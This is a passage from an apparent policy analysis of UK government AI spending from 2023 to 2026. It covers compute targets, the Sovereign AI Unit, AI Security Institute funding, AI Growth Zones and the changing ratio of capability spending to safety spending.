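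The £300 million is a commitment for the two machines together, and DSIT did not break it down by financial year. Public computing money fell by four fifths in August 2024 if measured by commitments, but hardly at all if measured by allocations, because the £1.3 billion had never been allocated.

Edinburgh had an empty £31 million building. Shortly before the cancellation became public, DSIT announced that Matt Clifford would draw up a plan for AI opportunities, including the infrastructure they would need.

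## How much public money stands behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan?

In June 2025 the Treasury gave the Action Plan just over £2 billion for the four years from April 2026. About half is for expanding the AIRR's public supercomputers, and up to a quarter is for backing British AI companies. The total also includes £240 million for the AI Security Institute. It excludes a new supercomputer at Edinburgh costing up to £750 million, although ministers have also quoted a different £2 billion figure that includes it. The October 2026 Budget came seven months into the four years, and DSIT had scheduled most of the new AI computing for 2027 or later.

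### From recommendations to a budget

When ministers accepted Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations in January 2025, they had no budget for most of the work. The Treasury had set departments' budgets only up to March 2026, but the expansion of public computing was meant to run until 2030. Accepting the recommendations was therefore a largely unfunded promise, much like the Conservatives' computing promises of 2023.

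Five months later, in *Spending Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury allocated £2 billion for AI from 2026/27 to 2029/30 and said this would fully deliver the commitments in the Action Plan. Labour had cancelled £1.3 billion of its predecessors' promises because the money was never in a budget. This £2 billion is budgeted, so a future government could cut it only by taking it out of a department's settlement.

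### The twentyfold target

The plan's best-known promise is to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) sets the target at 420 AI exaFLOPS, up from 21 in 2025. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.

The word "AI" in the unit matters because AI work can use less precise numbers, which chips process faster, and DSIT's definition does not set the level of precision. New machines could therefore reach 420 partly by being measured at lower precision. A fair test in 2030 would measure them at the same precision as the machines of 2025.

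Nearly all of the starting capacity is Isambard-AI in Bristol. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online map of public machines, lists Isambard-AI at 21 AI exaFLOPS and Dawn, in Cambridge, at one. In its report on the plan's first year, DSIT cited the launch of Isambard-AI as evidence that the government was already delivering the promised twentyfold expansion. But Isambard-AI can't count towards that expansion because it is already part of the baseline. Its funding also came from the Conservatives' £300 million of 2023, which Labour kept.

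The target is ambitious for its budget. Isambard-AI had a budget of £225 million for 21 AI exaFLOPS, or nearly £11 million per exaFLOPS. DSIT has a little over £1 billion to add another 399, or about £2.5 million each. To meet the target, the government therefore needs computing to cost about a quarter of what it did for Isambard-AI. That may well happen by 2029, since each generation of chips provides more computing per pound.

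### What the £2 billion contains

In DSIT's part of the Spending Review, the Treasury named four things that the money would pay for:

- a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR, with no price given
- up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit
- £240 million for the AI Security Institute
- £48 million for Tech Expert, a programme of university AI courses and scholarships.

The missing price appeared in other documents. A summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), put the computing share at around £1 billion, and DSIT's roadmap later gave it as "over £1 billion". Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* also traced the £1 billion to the Spending Review, so it is part of the £2 billion, not additional to it.

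The four items add up to about £1.8 billion. That leaves roughly £200 million of the plan's £2 billion for everything else, including AI fellowships and a fund to help businesses adopt AI. The remainder is approximate because the Treasury and DSIT described both the total and the AIRR's share as "over" a round number. The Treasury also mentioned £160 million for TechFirst, a technology skills programme, in the same sentence as the £2 billion, but did not make clear whether the £2 billion included it.

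The plan's headline £2 billion therefore includes the institute's £240 million for safety, about 12% of the total, so comparing £2 billion for growth with £240 million for safety counts the £240 million twice. Without it, the plan has about £1.76 billion. Some £1.5 billion of that is for capability, meaning computing and companies, and the rest is mostly for skills and adoption.

The Treasury described the same £2 billion in two ways. Its chapter on growth presented the money as investment in sovereign AI, computing, British firms, courses and adoption, and left out the institute. The institute's £240 million appears only in DSIT's settlement, more than 50 pages later. A reader who stopped at the growth chapter could easily have wrongly assumed that none of the £2 billion was for safety.

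The Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million differs from the institute's budget because part of it will buy shares in companies, which the government could later sell at a profit or a loss. The institute's spending on salaries and testing brings no money back. The £500 million is also a maximum, and ministers have variously described it as "up to", "almost" and simply £500 million. The Treasury classes share purchases, along with loans and guarantees, as financial transactions, and DSIT's capital budget includes about £900 million of these over the four years. The Treasury did not say how much of that is for the unit, but money for buying stakes in firms would naturally be counted there.

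### Edinburgh and the other £2 billion

The £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer is additional to the Action Plan's £2 billion. HM Treasury listed the supercomputer with DSIT's general research programmes, next to UKRI and the European research schemes, and covered the Action Plan in a separate paragraph. Adding the £750 million to the four items above would also bring their total to more than £2.5 billion, well over the Plan's £2 billion.

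The confusion began a month later, when DSIT promised in its Compute Roadmap to spend "up to £2 billion" on public computing by 2030. This total does include Edinburgh, which would get up to £750 million. Over £1 billion is for the AIRR, and up to about £250 million is for other things, such as software and technical support. None of it is for the institute or the Sovereign AI Unit.

Both totals include the AIRR's £1 billion, so their sum of £4 billion is at least £1 billion too high. The combined figure without double counting is between £2.75 billion and £3 billion, depending on whether the Action Plan's total already includes the roadmap's £250 million for software and support.

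Ministers have themselves blurred the distinction between total funding for computing and funding for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). In his foreword to DSIT's January 2026 report, Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wrote that the government had committed £2 billion to expand the country's computing capacity twentyfold. The twentyfold promise applies only to the AIRR, which has about half of that money.

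The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (February 2026) gives a third large total: UKRI will direct £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030. This includes money that UKRI will spend on DSIT's behalf, so it overlaps with both of the £2 billion totals, and adding it to either would count some money twice. The government did not give the size of the overlap.

It is debatable how far the Edinburgh supercomputer belongs in a comparison about AI. The Treasury said it would serve scientists working on drugs and vaccines, the climate, the weather and fusion power. It will replace ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer, so part of the £750 million maintains a service scientists already have. But DSIT chose a design that can also run AI, and the Conservatives had promised the earlier version of the machine as part of a package for AI and supercomputing. It is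 therefore fairest to give capability totals both with and without it.

Edinburgh's new funding is at least £50 million less than the £800 million that Labour cancelled in 2024. The Spending Review revived the project about ten months after the cancellation, giving the university a use for its £31 million building. According to UKRI, the money is for UKRI to invest, so the project now has an allocation and a budget holder, neither of which the 2023 version had.

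### What DSIT planned to build

DSIT divided the building work into two stages. The first began in 2025 and has about £1 billion, made up of Edinburgh's £750 million and around £250 million for AI computing. The second begins in 2027 and has up to £1 billion, including about £750 million to expand the AIRR. About three quarters of the AIRR's money therefore comes in the second stage. DSIT expected yearly investment in the AIRR to rise during the period and pass £300 million in 2029.

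DSIT had named sites for only some of the planned facilities. The Edinburgh machine is due to start work in early 2027, and DSIT expected it to be powerful enough to have ranked among the world's top five in July 2025. Edinburgh's computing centre also became the first National Supercomputing Centre, one of a planned network that will look after datasets, write software and train people to use the machines. DSIT had not yet chosen the other centres or named sites for the large AIRR machines that would provide most of the twentyfold increase.

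DSIT may not own all of those machines either. It planned to combine purpose-built supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, and to look for private partners to design, build and possibly run some of the systems. By January 2026 it had earmarked up to £250 million for the cloud capacity. This is probably the roadmap's first-stage money for AI computing, since the amounts match.

Renting computing capacity makes the target easier to reach, but that capacity is lost when the contract ends, whereas a supercomputer that the government buys in 2028 will still be there in 2031. If much of the 420 AI exaFLOPS turns out to be cloud capacity, keeping it will need new money after March 2030. DSIT left the decision on that funding to a later Spending Review.

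Some of the spending also replaces old equipment. DSIT warned in July 2025 that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. The warning covered research computers in general, not just those for AI, so it applies more to Edinburgh than to the AIRR, whose machines are new.

The £36 million Cambridge upgrade is the first sizeable addition to the AIRR with a published price. Ministers announced the sum in January 2026 and repeated it in February as part of UKRI's new AI strategy, stating in a note at the end of the release that it was not new. The upgrade was due to increase computing power sixfold by spring 2026.

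The upgrade also gives an estimate of what the target would cost. If Dawn had one AI exaFLOP and gains five more, each new one costs about £7 million. At that price, £1 billion would buy about 140, only a third of what DSIT needs. The estimate is crude because Dawn's figure is rounded to a single digit, and because DSIT will make its largest purchases later, when chips should be cheaper.

Some of the new capacity will go to safety work. DSIT guaranteed the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit their own tracks on the AIRR, and each can decide how to use its computing time. The institute is to use its share to test models, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT did not say how big either share would be.

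Even if the AIRR grew twentyfold, it would be small compared with private-sector computing. In the same roadmap, DSIT noted that the largest cloud companies had committed more than $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone, and said that public machines would make up only a small share of Britain's capacity. The AIRR gives British researchers and start-ups computing they could not otherwise afford, but it will not give the government as much computing as the companies that train the leading models.

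### Money for British companies

The Sovereign AI Unit started slowly. According to DSIT, in its first year the unit helped expand a fellowship that places AI specialists in British laboratories, and gave computing time to users including a University of Cambridge team that builds models for simulating new materials. The unit's £8 million grant to OpenBind was less than 2% of its £500 million in funding.

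The main investing was to start later. The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* scheduled the launch of a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for April 2026 at Wayve, a British driverless-car company. The fund is the same money as the unit's £500 million, under a new name. James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, became the unit's chair.

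Two further promises, each for £100 million, are easy to mix up. The first, from the November 2025 Budget, is that the state will spend up to £100 million as an early buyer of new AI chips, according to the UK government's *Budget backs technology firms to start-up, scale-up and stay in Britain*. This is an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product before it is finished. It gives a young chip company some certainty about sales, but normally costs the taxpayer nothing unless the company delivers chips that meet the agreed standard. An AI Hardware Plan followed in June 2026. Any money in that plan for early purchases of chips could be the same £100 million, so adding it to the total without checking could count it twice.

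The second is a competition for start-ups that can help with problems in public services, such as NHS waiting lists and cyber security. In the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, ministers described it as part of Sovereign AI's support for British firms. The prize money may therefore come out of the unit's £500 million. It is safest to assume so, because adding the two sums together could count the same £100 million twice.

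### The extra £140 million in October 2026

The October 2026 Budget increased the Sovereign AI Unit's funding, but the published figures differ slightly. On 24 October, HM Treasury announced an additional £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in companies. LBC reported another £60 million for contracts to use AI in areas including the NHS, which brings the total to £120 million. Professional Security reported that the figure in the Budget four days later was £140 million for the unit.

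techUK split the £140 million into £60 million for the fund and £80 million for research contracts, under which public bodies pay British firms to develop solutions to their problems. The £60 million for investment is the same in both versions. The difference of £20 million must therefore lie in the contracts or in something that one source included and another left out.

The Treasury may have raised the contract money from £60 million to £80 million in the days before the Budget. Alternatively, the £140 million may include the Advanced Chip Design Academy, a training scheme that techUK priced at between £18 million and £20 million. Two sums of £60 million plus £20 million for the academy would total £140 million.

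techUK's own figures fit the first explanation better. It listed the academy separately from the £80 million, and put the whole AI package at more than £700 million. Its other items add up to about £683 million, so the total passes £700 million only if the academy is extra. But techUK may have reached its total by adding up its own list, in which case the total would repeat any mistake in the list. The £20 million remains unexplained.

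The choice makes little difference overall. The increase, which includes both sums of £60 million, is £140 million, or at least £120 million if the academy is part of it. It raises the unit's maximum from £500 million to about £640 million. Neither techUK nor Professional Security gave a period for the new money. techUK called the amount modest by the standards of global AI investment and thought the unit's value would depend on whether it could take start-ups from successful trials to government contracts.

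### What the government had delivered by late 2026

The table lists each sum once. Indented items are probably part of the item above them.

| Item | Amount | Period | Status | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR expansion | Over £1 billion | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Allocated; most building due from 2027 | Yes, in June 2025 |
| – Cloud capacity | Up to £250 million | Not given | Earmarked by January 2026 | Probably not |
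| – Cambridge upgrade | £36 million | Not given | Due by spring 2026 | Probably not |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Allocated; fund launch set for April 2026 | Yes, in June 2025 |
| – Public services competition | £100 million | Not given | Announced | Probably not |
| AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Allocated | No, it continues earlier funding at a lower level |
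| Tech Expert | £48 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Allocated | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Rest of the Action Plan's £2 billion | About £200 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Allocated | Unclear |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Allocated; due in early 2027 | Yes, but it revives a cancelled project |
| Early purchase of AI chips | Up to £100 million | Not given | Promised in November 2025 | Unclear |
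| Addition for the Sovereign AI Unit | £140 million | Not given | Announced in October 2026 | Yes, the Budget called it additional |

On these figures, the government has promised about £1.74 billion for AI computing and companies since June 2025, or £2.49 billion including Edinburgh. Several of the amounts in both totals are maximums, so actual spending could be lower. If the chip purchases are part of the Sovereign AI Unit's budget, both totals are also £100 million too high. Neither total includes the £300 million that paid for the first AIRR machines or the public cost of the Growth Zones.

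DSIT said in January 2026 that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. The share of actions completed gives almost no indication of the share of money spent, because the actions vary enormously in size. One is to appoint experts to promote AI in particular industries, while another is to multiply national computing capacity by 20, which needs £1 billion.

By computing power, the government had barely begun. The machines running in January 2026 were Isambard-AI and Dawn, which together had about 22 of the 420 AI exaFLOPS, and both came from the previous government's programme. With the Cambridge upgrade in place, the total would be about 27, or 6% of the target. (The Edinburgh machine will not help much with this measure unless ministers decide to count it, because it is not part of the AIRR.)

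DSIT's wording that January also suggests that few of the larger contracts existed. It said it had "earmarked" the money for cloud capacity and "will" procure the Cambridge upgrade, and neither word means that a contract had been signed or money paid. The £8 million for OpenBind was the only sum that DSIT reported the Sovereign AI Unit had handed over.

None of this shows that the programme was late, because the Spending Review money became available only in April 2026 and DSIT had always planned to do most of the AIRR work from 2027. If the government had spent half the money by autumn 2026, it would have been well ahead of its timetable and would have paid more for chips than it needed to.

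The greater risk comes from the reorganisation of July 2026. DSIT, which wrote the timetable, no longer exists, and DBIST, the business department that probably inherited the AIRR, has to find sites, private partners and suppliers for the largest part of the work. A supercomputer on this scale takes years to plan. DSIT wanted to add another 399 AI exaFLOPS, and if a quarter of that comes from the cloud, the rest is about 14 times Isambard-AI's capacity. Isambard-AI took 20 months from the announcement of its £225 million in funding to its full launch. If the new machines took as long, DBIST would need to place its main orders by spring 2028 to have the capacity running by the start of 2030.

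## Who pays for the AI Growth Zones?

If the AI Growth Zones are built, private companies will pay for almost all of the construction. DSIT claimed £28.2 billion of investment for the five zones, while the public spending it announced for them comes to about £30 million. The government also helps developers through electricity discounts and a guarantee on one developer's loans, which don't appear as spending in a department's budget. Much of the private money is still a forecast. In April 2026 two of the zones had no investor, and OpenAI paused the best-known project in a third.

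### What a site gets

DSIT's policy paper *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) is the main description of the zones' benefits, which begin with help in getting planning permission. Ministers promised to protect land for the zones and, where necessary, to decide applications in place of councils. They also set up a £4.5 million national team to advise councils on AI data centres and give them grants. According to europeanpowell's *Zoned by the Applicants*, national guidance since August 2026 has been that English planners should give "substantial weight" to Growth Zone proposals. Three of the five zones are in Scotland and Wales, where devolved governments control planning, so these reforms don't apply there.

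A connection to the electricity grid is harder to get than planning permission. Ofgem, the energy regulator, said in June 2026 that 315 data centres were waiting for a connection, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*. DSIT wants to let the zones take over capacity when other projects leave the queue, and to reserve capacity for them at particular points on the network. It is also exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines.

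Priority in the queue needs no public money, but it can make other projects wait longer. Much of this priority was still only a proposal in autumn 2026. The UK government consulted on the rules in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), and a further consultation, Ofgem's *Proposed data centre connection reforms*, closed in September. Ofgem proposed clearing speculative projects from the queue by charging developers a fee that they would lose if they dropped out.

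Each zone's local area gets an "initial" grant of up to £5 million. The grant pays for help with AI adoption, local research and start-ups, and none of it goes towards building data centres.

English councils can also keep all the growth in business rates (the tax on commercial property) inside a zone for 25 years, starting in April 2027. DSIT expected this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each finished site. Councils normally split this growth with central government, so the Treasury gives up its share. This costs the Treasury money only if the data centre would have opened without the zone.

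| Benefit | Published amount | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning help | £4.5 million for a national team | Taxpayers |
| Grid priority | None | Other projects in the queue, through delay |
| Electricity discount | Up to £24 per megawatt-hour | Possibly other electricity users |
| Local grant | Up to £5 million per zone | Taxpayers |
| Business rates kept locally | £5 million to £10 million a year per finished site | Central government, for its usual share |
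| Loan guarantee | £202 million, in Lanarkshire only | Taxpayers, if the borrower defaults |

### The electricity discount

The electricity discount could be worth more to a developer than anything else in the package. From April 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation in time, eligible data centres will pay up to £24 less per megawatt-hour in Scotland and up to £14 less in the North East. Cumbria also has a discount rate, although it has no zone yet. DSIT offered no discount for Oxfordshire or Wales.

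DSIT estimated that a 500-megawatt (MW) data centre could save up to £80 million a year. This figure matches the Scottish rate for a site running at about three quarters of full power. A site in the North East with the same usage would save about £47 million. One large Scottish data centre could therefore save more each year than the £60 million DSIT had planned for the institute, but the money would not come from the government's budget.

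The discount for data centres would come from savings on running Britain's grid. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the network can carry south. The system operator then pays some of them to switch off and pays other power stations to replace them, and electricity users cover the bill. A data centre near the wind farms can reduce these "constraint costs" by using some of the surplus, as the law firm CMS explains in *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025). DSIT plans to pass the savings on to the data centres through lower charges, and promised that other billpayers would pay nothing extra.

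That promise holds only if the savings are at least as large as the discount. Data centres run day and night, including on calm days when Scotland has no surplus wind power. If a company would have chosen Scotland without the discount, the discount deprives other users of a saving they would have shared.

Other users may also gain, because large new customers help pay for pylons and cables whose cost is mostly fixed. In *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*, Boswall expects this benefit to last as long as the network assets. These transmission costs are due to rise from £8.9 billion in 2026/27 to £13.6 billion in 2030/31, but data centres that pay reduced charges contribute less to them. The discount will probably cost other users little, though DSIT has not shown that it will cost them nothing. DSIT plans a review in 2030.

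Under the UK government's *Proposed legislative changes to support implementation of the British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme* (2026), the Treasury would pay to stop an exemption for manufacturers from raising other people's bills. DSIT's plan for the Growth Zones includes no such payment, so the discount adds nothing to public spending.

### The five zones

When it invited bids, DSIT said it would work with network operators to bring each zone to at least 500MW, enough for about two million homes, according to DCD, a data centre trade publication. The table uses that target for sites without a separate figure.

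| Zone | Private investment claimed | Planned power | Public money | Latest reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | No figure | 500MW or more | Up to £5 million | No private partner in April |
| North East England | £10 billion from Blackstone, plus an estimate of up to £20 billion | 500MW or more | Up to £5 million | Building under way in places by March; none at Cobalt Park in April |
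| North Wales | No figure | 500MW or more | Up to £5 million | No private partner in April |
| South Wales | £10 billion | 500MW or more | Up to £5 million | First customer for computing capacity announced |
| Lanarkshire | £8.2 billion | Up to 500MW | Up to £5 million, plus a £202 million guarantee and a £35 million public bank commitment | One data centre expanding and a second under construction in August |

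Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs* reports that two zones have no partners. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* cites an August analysis of planning data that found patchy activity across the zones.

DSIT did not explain how it reached £28.2 billion, but the three firmest figures in the table, £10 billion from Blackstone, £10 billion for South Wales and £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire, add up to exactly that amount. That sum includes nothing for Culham or North Wales. If DSIT added these figures, more than a third of its total was for South Wales, where the government was still looking for an investor when it announced the zone in November 2025. techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of "national renewal"* (2025) described the £10 billion as an expectation for the next decade. DSIT nevertheless wrote in January 2026 that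 the zones were "generating" the full £28.2 billion.

The total also appears to leave out the weakest figure, £20 billion of potential investment in the North East. The government's headline figure for the region was £30 billion, as the blogger peteski22 (2026) noted in *AI Growth Zones*, and Blackstone accounts for £10 billion of it. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, asked DSIT about the other £20 billion under freedom of information law. According to europeanpowell, who advised the group on its October 2026 report, DSIT replied that it was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. This means that no company had promised the money.

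### Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion

Lanarkshire's funding is the easiest to break down because the zone's developer has borrowed money and published some of the terms. The £8.2 billion is private investment promised for the whole site over several years. DataVita, a Scottish data centre company, leads the project with CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI computing. They pledged £1.5 billion for an AI cloud service, according to Computer Weekly's *Scotland gets AI growth zone boost in Lanarkshire*, and that sum is probably part of the £8.2 billion.

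The government's announcement also included a community fund of up to £543 million over 15 years. The money is to come from the site itself as data centres open, not from a public grant, according to DSIT's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities*. If the developer builds less, the fund will presumably be smaller.

By August 2026 DataVita had secured about £300 million in loans to expand one data centre and build another. That is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion. Three commercial banks agreed to lend £252.5 million, and the state-owned National Wealth Fund guaranteed 80% of that, or £202 million. The Scottish National Investment Bank, which the Scottish Government owns, committed another £35 million.

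The direct government grant for Lanarkshire is therefore up to £5 million, or about 0.06% of the headline figure. The public share of the risk is much larger, because the guarantee and the Scottish bank's money together cover nearly four fifths of the £300 million package. CoreWeave has contracted for the full capacity of both data centres for 15 years, according to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026). This makes repayment more likely but also dependent on one customer.

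The fund said the deal would strengthen Britain's "sovereign" AI capability. The data centres will be in Britain, but all their capacity will go to CoreWeave, so the guarantee provides no free computing time for the institute or university researchers.

The power supply for the wider site is more doubtful. DataVita promised more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and battery capacity connected directly to the data centres, according to Data Centre & Network News' *DataVita's North Lanarkshire site named AI Growth Zone*. In July 2026 a Guardian investigation found that the developers had misrepresented their power plans, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). The Morning Star reported that the Guardian found little evidence that they could deliver the 800MW of wind and 400MW of solar they had claimed. Britain's largest onshore wind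 farm produces about two thirds of a gigawatt, less than the wind power claimed for this site.

Six weeks later, in the Cabinet Office release about the £300 million, DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said that work was well advanced and every megawatt was under contract. In the same release, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, called the investment proof that the zones were working. These statements are good evidence for the first two data centres, but they don't answer the doubts about powering the rest of the site. TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* reports that the Scottish Parliament has since backed what amounts to a moratorium on the largest data centres, which could hold up later stages.

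### Are the pledges real?

In March 2026 the Guardian reported that "the money isn't real" in the government's AI investment announcements. It also suggested that some of the data centres might not be new and that the jobs were unaccounted for. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny* that the figures described a pipeline of projects at different stages. He said that nobody was claiming tens of billions of pounds' worth of data centres were already running, and that builders had started work in parts of the North East.

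Narayan's defence is partly reasonable, since a large data centre takes years to build. But in making it, Narayan concedes the main point, that the headline figures measure what companies may spend. The government could have avoided much of the criticism by publishing signed contracts separately from its own estimates.

Ministers will find it harder to show that the data centres are new. According to europeanpowell, ten large data centres in the North East already had planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government announced the zone. The zone cannot have caused those plans, but it could still affect whether and when the owners build, because the electricity discount and the grid reforms came later.

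The job figures have a similar weakness. Ministers told Parliament that a claim of 4,000 jobs in Northumberland had come from the county council, according to Foxglove (2026), a campaign group that checked the claim with the Financial Times. DSIT later acknowledged that the estimates for the North East came from the developer, and that it had scaled one of them down to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. A minister's breakdown of 1,600 direct jobs in the North East put 1,200 in construction, leaving 400 permanent posts. Dods Political Intelligence reported that the government said it had made no specific assumptions about what or where the indirect jobs would be.

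### Stargate UK and the Microsoft site

Stargate UK was the most prominent company pledge in any of the zones. OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the London data centre firm Nscale announced it in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. In the announcement, OpenAI said only that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, possibly rising to 31,000. The companies named only one site, Cobalt Park, near Newcastle.

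OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. At that point nobody had applied for planning permission for new data centres at Cobalt Park or started building them, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement (cited in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

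The Conservative science spokesman, Ben Spencer, accused Labour of seeking headlines from big technology companies while neglecting what attracts investment. DSIT replied that it was working to create the right conditions and was still talking to OpenAI, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). Bill McCluggage, a former senior government IT official, thought OpenAI's stated reasons were genuine but that it was also limiting its risks before a stock market flotation. His explanation fits the timing, because the discount for the North East was only a year away and a company worried mainly about electricity could have kept preparing the site.

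As of October 2026, Stargate UK was still on hold. OpenAI had not taken the chips but said it was still exploring the project, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. The pause did not free any government money, because OpenAI had planned to rent the chips from Nscale.

That month Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for another Nscale project, a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex. The site is outside the five zones, so the loss of the contract doesn't reduce the £28.2 billion. The local network operator had told Nscale not to expect enough power until the early 2030s. Nscale called this a London-wide grid problem that didn't affect its other contracts, and said it remained committed to the site. The power delay at Loughton shows why developers would want the place in the grid queue that a Growth Zone offers,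 even without a grant.

Dan Tomlinson, the growth minister, said data centre construction would continue as "essential infrastructure", according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*. But he said developers would have to create jobs and invest in local communities to get government support. Narayan has proposed giving faster planning and grid access to companies that accept such terms. That would move some of the cost of local benefits from the £5 million grants to developers.

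### What can be set against the institute's budget

A fair figure for the zones is up to £29.5 million: £25 million in local grants and £4.5 million for the planning team. This is a maximum partly because the planning team also helps councils outside the zones. DSIT gave no budget for the unit that runs the programme. The £29.5 million is about half of what DSIT planned to give the AI Security Institute for 2026/27 alone, and less than 2% of the £1.74 billion promised for public AI computing and British AI companies. A stricter count could leave out the grants, which mostly support skills and adoption, without changing the overall comparison much.

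The £202 million guarantee belongs on a separate line with the Scottish bank's £35 million, which the bank should get back. If DataVita defaulted and the National Wealth Fund had to pay the full guarantee, the cost would exceed three years of the institute's budget as planned before the October increase. Business rates could also become a measurable cost after April 2027, once there are finished sites paying them. The comparison excludes the £28.2 billion because it is private money.

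## How large is the gap, and how has it moved since 2023?

After the October 2026 Budget, the government had promised about £1.77 billion for AI computing, British AI companies and the Growth Zones, and £360 million for the AI Security Institute. That is a ratio of 4.9 to 1 and a difference of £1.41 billion. Including the Edinburgh supercomputer raises the ratio to 7 to 1 and the difference to £2.16 billion. The ratio has swung widely since 2023, mostly because ministers promised money for computers, cancelled it and then promised it again.

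### The gap at five dates

The table gives the gap as a ratio and as a difference in pounds, with and without the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The promises of 2023 included an exascale machine for all of science, and the Edinburgh supercomputer is a later version of that project. A comparison between 2023 and 2026 is therefore consistent only if it includes the project at both dates or at neither.

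| Date | Institute | Capability without the national supercomputer | Gap | Capability with it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | £100 million | £100 million | 1 to 1; no difference | £900 million | 9 to 1; £800 million |
| November 2023 | £100 million | £800 million | 8 to 1; £700 million | £1.6 billion | 16 to 1; £1.5 billion |
| August 2024 | £100 million | £300 million | 3 to 1; £200 million | £300 million | 3 to 1; £200 million |
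| June 2025 | £240 million | £1.5 billion | 6.3 to 1; £1.26 billion | £2.25 billion | 9.4 to 1; £2.01 billion |
| October 2026 | £360 million | £1.77 billion | 4.9 to 1; £1.41 billion | £2.52 billion | 7 to 1; £2.16 billion |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly cover the four years from April 2026. Most of the earlier figures had no stated period, so the ratios for 2023 and 2024 are rougher.

### The promises of 2023

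In March 2023 ministers promised about £900 million for computing, and in April they promised £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, the institute's predecessor. The computing promise was about nine times as large, and the exascale computer accounted for the whole difference.

By the end of November, ministers had added £200 million for the AIRR and £500 million for other AI computing, which brought the total to about £1.6 billion. They announced no new sum for the institute, so the ratio rose to 16 to 1. (The government's own total was "more than £1.5 billion", which gives at least 15 to 1.)

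That peak includes £1.3 billion of computing promises that had no budget, but leaves out DSIT's conditional promise to keep funding the institute at its 2024/25 level until 2030, because DSIT never gave the amount. If that level was £50 million a year, counting five more years would have added £250 million to the institute's side and cut the ratio to 4.6 to 1.

It is unclear how much of the £100 million was for safety. *UK PM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the announcement had stressed AI capabilities as well as safety, but that Rishi Sunak had since said the Taskforce would "be about safety". If only half of the money went to safety, the ratio in November 2023 was above 30 to 1. The peak could therefore have been far higher or far lower than 16 to 1, depending on which promises are counted.

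### The fall after the election

In the summer of 2024, Labour cancelled £1.3 billion of planned computing spending, leaving £300 million for the Bristol and Cambridge machines. This reduced the ratio of computing funding to the institute's funding from 16:1 to 3:1, although the institute's own funding did not increase.

The ratio did not fall if the 2023 figures exclude unfunded promises. The AIRR had £300 million in both November 2023 and August 2024, so the ratio was 3 to 1 at both dates. The change of government altered what ministers said they would build, but it didn't move money from computing to safety.

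### The rise in June 2025

The Spending Review gave just over £1 billion to the AI Research Resource (AIRR) and up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI Unit. Together, that £1.5 billion is about 6.3 times the institute's £240 million. Funding for AI capability was five times its August 2024 level, while the institute's total was 2.4 times its original £100 million. Much of the institute's increase reflects a longer funding period, since £240 million over four years is £60 million a year.

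The £750 million for Edinburgh's supercomputer brings the ratio to 9.4 to 1. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* noted that ministers committed the money before giving firm details of the machine's capacity.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Edinburgh Supercomputer Receives £750m Funding Boost for AI and Scientific Research* described the award as reversing Labour's decision of the year before. That is right about the project, although the new sum is at least £50 million smaller than the one cancelled. Across public computing as a whole, Labour promised more than it had cancelled. It had cut £1.3 billion and now promised £1.75 billion for the AIRR and Edinburgh together.

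### The fall in October 2026

Between the Spending Review and the Budget of October 2026, the government committed up to £100 million for early purchases of AI chips and up to £29.5 million for the Growth Zones. This raised capability money to £1.63 billion, 6.8 times the institute's funding. The Budget then added £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit and £120 million for the institute, and the ratio fell to 4.9 to 1.

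The difference in pounds nevertheless grew by £20 million, from £1.39 billion to £1.41 billion, because capability received more of the new money. The ratio fell because the new money was split only 1.2 to 1 in favour of capability, compared with 6.8 to 1 for the existing money.

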